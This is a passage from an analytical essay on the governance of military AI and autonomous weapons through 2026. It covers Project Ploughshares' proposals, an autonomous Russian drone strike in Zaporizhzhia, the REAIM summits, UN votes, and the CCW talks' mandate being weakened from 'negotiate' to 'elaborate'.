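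The problem of what to require would remain. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), complains that most proposals call vaguely for meaningful human control without first working out what the human involvement is for. Part of this criticism applies to Marijan's 2024 article. The five conditions are more specific than the phrase "meaningful human control", but "timely" intervention could mean within ten seconds or within an hour, and she doesn't specify which.

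### Iran and the Pentagon's budget request

The next large case came in 2026, when the United States attacked Iran. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* links the first day's strikes to the Maven Smart System, Palantir-built targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. The system takes in imagery and intercepted signals and uses AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, to process the data quickly. Drone Wars UK considers it "highly likely" that Iranian naval sites were among the hundreds of targets fed into the system.

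That is an inference about naval sites, and it does not establish that software recommended the school at Minab. Maven's recommendations also go through the chain of command for approval, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy institute cep. If Marijan is right about cognitive compression, the value of that approval depends on how much time and information the people giving it have, but nobody outside the US military knows how much they had in Iran. Marijan has not tried to answer that question in print. Her summer 2026 article for Project Ploughshares mentions the Iran operation once, alongside Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, as a reason military AI was no longer a niche subject.

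She gives more attention to money. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for US$54 billion for the office that oversees its drone warfare, about 240 times the US$226 million it had in 2026. Marijan writes that the budget is "set to" grow by this amount, which is too strong for a request that Congress can cut, though even a tenth of the sum would be a huge increase. She adds that private investors put nearly US$48 billion into defence AI in 2025. Much of the Pentagon's request is for autonomous systems themselves, so it was still pursuing the weapons she wrote about in 2022 while she was writing about software that advises people.

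### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had no link to an operator. According to Meduza's summary of that investigation, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian experts believe somebody programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. They believe that as it approached, onboard software was meant to choose the exact target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise.

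The evidence for this is physical and fairly good. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one emitted no radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so they could see the stored terrain images it used to navigate. They could also read the recognition code, as Katola reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers do, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

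The newspaper got all of this from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. They showed the reporters two wrecked drones with modules inside, but the article includes no picture of the drone that killed the three people.

Experts quoted in the coverage believe these were the first people killed by a Russian weapon with no human in the loop. Ukraine may have killed people this way earlier. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test two years before in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated that account as unconfirmed.

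The Zaporizhzhia drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it is weak support for the view that the machine's choice of target is the main danger. A person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be. According to The Insider, the drone then failed to get round a building and blew up before reaching the target it had selected. An ordinary inaccurate missile could have killed the same three people. But because the drone had no link to an operator, nobody had a chance to see them on video and turn it away.

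Project Ploughshares does not appear to have commented on the strike. Marijan had finished her summer article before the middle of June, and her recent work would explain only part of what happened. Time pressure and officers' trust in what their screens show matter in Gaza, but a drone without a radio link is attractive because the enemy can't jam it. Her 2022 article comes closer to describing this case. She wrote that "a few lines of code and new sensors" could decide whether a weapon was autonomous, and making the drone in Zaporizhzhia autonomous took a camera, some software and a cheap computer. The computer, at least, had to cross a border, and the institute has traced parts like that for decades.

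## Summits, UN votes and the treaty mandate that failed, 2022 to November 2026

The drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia eight weeks before the GGE opened the last session of its three-year mandate. By then governments were also discussing military AI at the REAIM summits and in the UN General Assembly. Project Ploughshares wrote about all these talks and twice sent recommendations to the UN.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

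The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) and co-hosted the first two, in The Hague in February 2023 and in Seoul in September 2024. Each summit ends with a non-binding document that governments may endorse. This lets them discuss testing, training or accountability before they agree on what a treaty would prohibit, but they can also drop a promise later without breaking the law.

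US support gave the process much of its early influence. As the first summit closed, the United States released a draft of its own Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, a non-binding list of principles that includes human oversight, reliability and accountability. More than 60 countries endorsed the declaration, but in late 2025 Project Ploughshares saw no sign that the Trump administration intended to support it.

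The summits also lost support. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document, though China did not. There was no summit in 2025, and only 35 countries endorsed the "Pathways to Action" at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China and the United States did not. In her summer 2026 article for Project Ploughshares, Marijan treats the American retreat as more significant than China's absence, since China had not endorsed the Seoul document either. The United States also sent a much smaller delegation to Spain than to the earlier summits.

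Project Ploughshares' *GC REAIM Symposium* (2025) announced Marijan as a presenter at a June 2025 meeting in The Hague, between summits, on the work of an expert commission that grew out of the first summit. She probably attended the A Coruña summit, because her article describes panel discussions and a participant's answer to a question there, though she never says she attended. The article mentions no role for her in the 2023 and 2024 summits.

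In Spain, she was most interested in a Dutch model for governing military AI, in which defence authorities work with universities, companies and civil society. Defence departments have always talked to their contractors but seldom let non-governmental organisations help shape policy. One participant attributed the Dutch approach to a national culture of adaptation and a tolerance for managed risk. Some panellists worried about creeping militarisation and about defence priorities narrowing what scholars choose to study.

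Marijan thinks the future of REAIM may depend on whether other middle powers find this model attractive. She doesn't say what it has changed. Taking part in discussions gives an outside group information and perhaps some influence over details, but her article names no system that the Dutch military altered or gave up because a university or a campaigner objected. She could have started looking for the model's drawbacks by examining her own institute's defence department grants.

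### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes by majority, so a single country can't block a resolution, but its resolutions on disarmament don't bind anyone. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on them first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

The committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The next year it voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly then ordered informal consultations in New York for 2025, Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* for the Arms Control Association. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Votes in favour rose to 163 in 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states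 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

Little can be inferred from these changes, because the 2025 resolution gained eight votes in under four weeks, between the committee and the full Assembly. The Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The wording matters more. The Assembly asked the CCW's members to work towards completing their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which left the timing to the CCW and its consensus rule. Project Ploughshares found the 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI "noticeably more muted" than those of 2024, but gave no examples.

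Project Ploughshares made its main contribution on autonomous weapons in May 2024 with its *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The institute asked for a binding treaty that would ban outright autonomous weapons that target people and autonomy in nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. States would sort the remaining systems by risk. Those that endanger civilians' health and safety would need demonstrable human control "in time and space", moderate-risk systems would be subject to transparency rules, and voluntary good practice might be enough for low-risk ones. Any system that couldn't meet the standard of control for its category would be illegal.

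This is more specific than most of what the institute has written about a treaty. Sorting weapons by risk would be difficult, because the same drone with the same software might be low-risk against a warship in open sea and high-risk against a truck in a city. The category would have to depend on how the weapon is used as well as what it is. The institute didn't say who would classify a weapon, or what would happen if its owner put it in the wrong category.

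### A second UN track, on military AI

In 2024 the General Assembly opened a separate discussion of AI in the military domain, which covers decision-support software and much else that a treaty on autonomous weapons might miss. Project Ploughshares responded to the UN's request for views with its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), dated 10 April, which the UN included in the Secretary-General's report that year.

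The institute now put decision-support systems first, after giving them one sentence in 2024. It asked states for norms, regulations and training requirements that would help operators understand their software and resist automation bias. It also asked for export controls and technology impact assessments, because civilian AI can pass into military use without proper testing. Its last concern was that many governments lack the expertise to take part in the talks. It wanted states to build that expertise with the UN's disarmament office and proposed teaching sessions at the coming summit in Spain.

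The institute complained that outsiders can't tell how often operators reject recommendations from systems such as Lavender, yet it didn't ask states to publish the figure, which would have been a modest and useful request. The submission ends with a call for "concrete, enforceable frameworks", but it proposes no treaty on military AI, and a government could carry out many of its recommendations alone.

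In November 2025 the First Committee approved a further resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States explained its vote by saying the resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

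The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first of its kind under UN auspices. Marijan had earlier called it the next test for middle powers. There seems to be no public record of the institute taking part. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security-policy centre, raises the possibility of a permanent forum to bring the scattered initiatives together, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this hard.

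### Three years of work on a text

In 2023, the CCW's members gave the GGE its last mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. Delegates could therefore spend three years on the wording of rules before agreeing whether the rules would be legally binding. They met for ten days a year under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, to edit the rolling text.

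Support for negotiating a treaty based on that text grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis, and by the end of the year there were 46. Another 26 joined at the March 2026 session, helped by a statement from the African members. By 4 September 2026 the total was 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. These figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project.

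The same monitors counted how often each country spoke in March, and support for a legally binding instrument looks weaker among the most frequent speakers. Of the top 26, 13 supported one, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Russia spoke the most. Signing a joint statement shows a state's preference, but that state may have much less at stake than one that contests every paragraph.

The convention's annual meeting in November 2025 shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions after members struggled to find a country willing to chair it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

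In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, writes that many delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. An officer who sincerely trusts a wrong recommendation and approves it in 20 seconds has arguably acted in good faith but has exercised very little control.

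On 4 September the GGE adopted its final report by consensus. In den Bosch summarised it a week later at a preparatory meeting (automatic transcript: United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The agreed elements include a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and provisions on responsibility. The chair called this "a monumental result".

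Austria's delegate was less pleased, saying that a few countries had forced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The GGE did not recommend negotiations. It asked the Review Conference in November to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

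Russia welcomed the report in September, but in the same speech its delegate said that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that the GGE should "remain a forum for discussions". These positions were an early sign of the trouble in November.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and stalled the same day over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally.

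Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened.

| Time | What was on the table |
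|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
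| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Delegates in the corridors said its head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The decisive meetings were closed, so the account of the last hours depends on what delegates chose to pass on.

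In the final decision, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The word "elaborate" may be a smaller loss than the vagueness of "an instrument". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the expert group's mandate leaves open whether its instrument will be binding or prohibit anything.

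The American position differed from Russia's but had much the same effect. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by NPR and Politico. Løvold concludes that both governments got what they had sought. That slightly overstates the result for Washington, which got two years instead of five and an instrument that could still become binding. The published accounts do not show whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had given way.

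Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. This fits the institute's earlier suspicion that some states are happy to let Russia block them. Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of binding rules softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Nakamitsu has a point, since the GGE's mandate was running out and a complete failure could have ended its work. But the campaign's description is more accurate when the outcome is compared with what most of the members had asked for on Tuesday.

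The majority had another option under Article 8 of the convention. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must call a conference if more than half of the members agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65, and 70 members had already said they were ready to negotiate. But the convention requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention itself, by consensus, so an objector could still try to block the result at the conference.

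### Marijan's two tracks

The institute had expected little from the CCW. In *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, it said the consensus rule produced "well-intentioned paralysis" and complained that the frank discussion at side events seldom reached the formal sessions. It thought the forum was probably no longer useful. For 2026, it saw a choice between continuing the talks there, moving them to another forum, and settling for voluntary pledges.

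By the summer Marijan was proposing that middle powers both keep up the pressure in UN forums and form smaller coalitions outside the consensus rule, possibly through REAIM. The coalitions could align what they demand from suppliers, agree on who is accountable at each stage of a weapon's life, and develop shared expectations for its use. Her article links to SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025), which similarly describes the CCW as still the main forum, but with new and hybrid processes gaining ground.

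Procurement is the most promising part. If Canada, the Netherlands and Spain refused to buy targeting software unless it recorded every recommendation and how long an officer spent reviewing it, suppliers would have a commercial reason to build in the record. The three governments would also learn something about those 20-second approvals, and Russia would be unable to block the requirement.

Some people would drop the UN track, or at least stop expecting it to produce law. They argue that diplomats who draft binding rules lose touch with what armed forces actually do. The GGE is open to this criticism in one respect, because its mandate leaves out decision-support systems. Marijan cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and his co-author Lauren Kahn, who make the more positive suggestion that states should build on REAIM, which could produce practical rules and adapt them as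 the technology changes.

The charge is weak when applied to the text itself. Russia and the United States were among the most frequent speakers in the GGE's last two sessions, and Britain, which resisted binding rules, praised the outcome. If anything, the military powers had too much influence on the wording. The voluntary route has not been more practical lately, either. REAIM's endorsements fell from about 60 to 35, while the number of states ready to negotiate in Geneva rose from 42 to 76. Endorsing a declaration is different from supporting a negotiation, but it is hard to see from these numbers why REAIM should be the realistic option.

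A second complaint is that "ban or bust" talk, which treats anything short of a treaty as failure, hides what governments already agree on. This complaint partly applies to the institute. In late 2025 it saw "only a fragile semblance of consensus on even the most basic definitions", and within a year the GGE had agreed on a description of the weapons and on a requirement for human judgement and control. But the institute's 2024 submission left room for voluntary practice, and the two-track proposal is not an ultimatum.

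The value of the September agreement depends on how states interpret it. If each state may choose its own methods of control, as Russia says, an army could endorse every element and carry on as before. Campaigners are right that the agreement isn't enough, but they would do better to quote the agreed elements to governments than to dismiss them. Coalitions of the kind Marijan wants could also write those elements into purchasing contracts without waiting for 2028.

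A bigger problem is that her proposal's two tracks need different partners. Austria, Brazil and Mexico want a treaty, but aligned purchasing would matter most among countries with large defence industries or budgets, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The EU diplomats named all three among the governments that resisted binding rules. South Korea co-hosted the first two REAIM summits. A coalition that included South Korea might agree on good procurement standards, then split over a proposal in Geneva to make them law.
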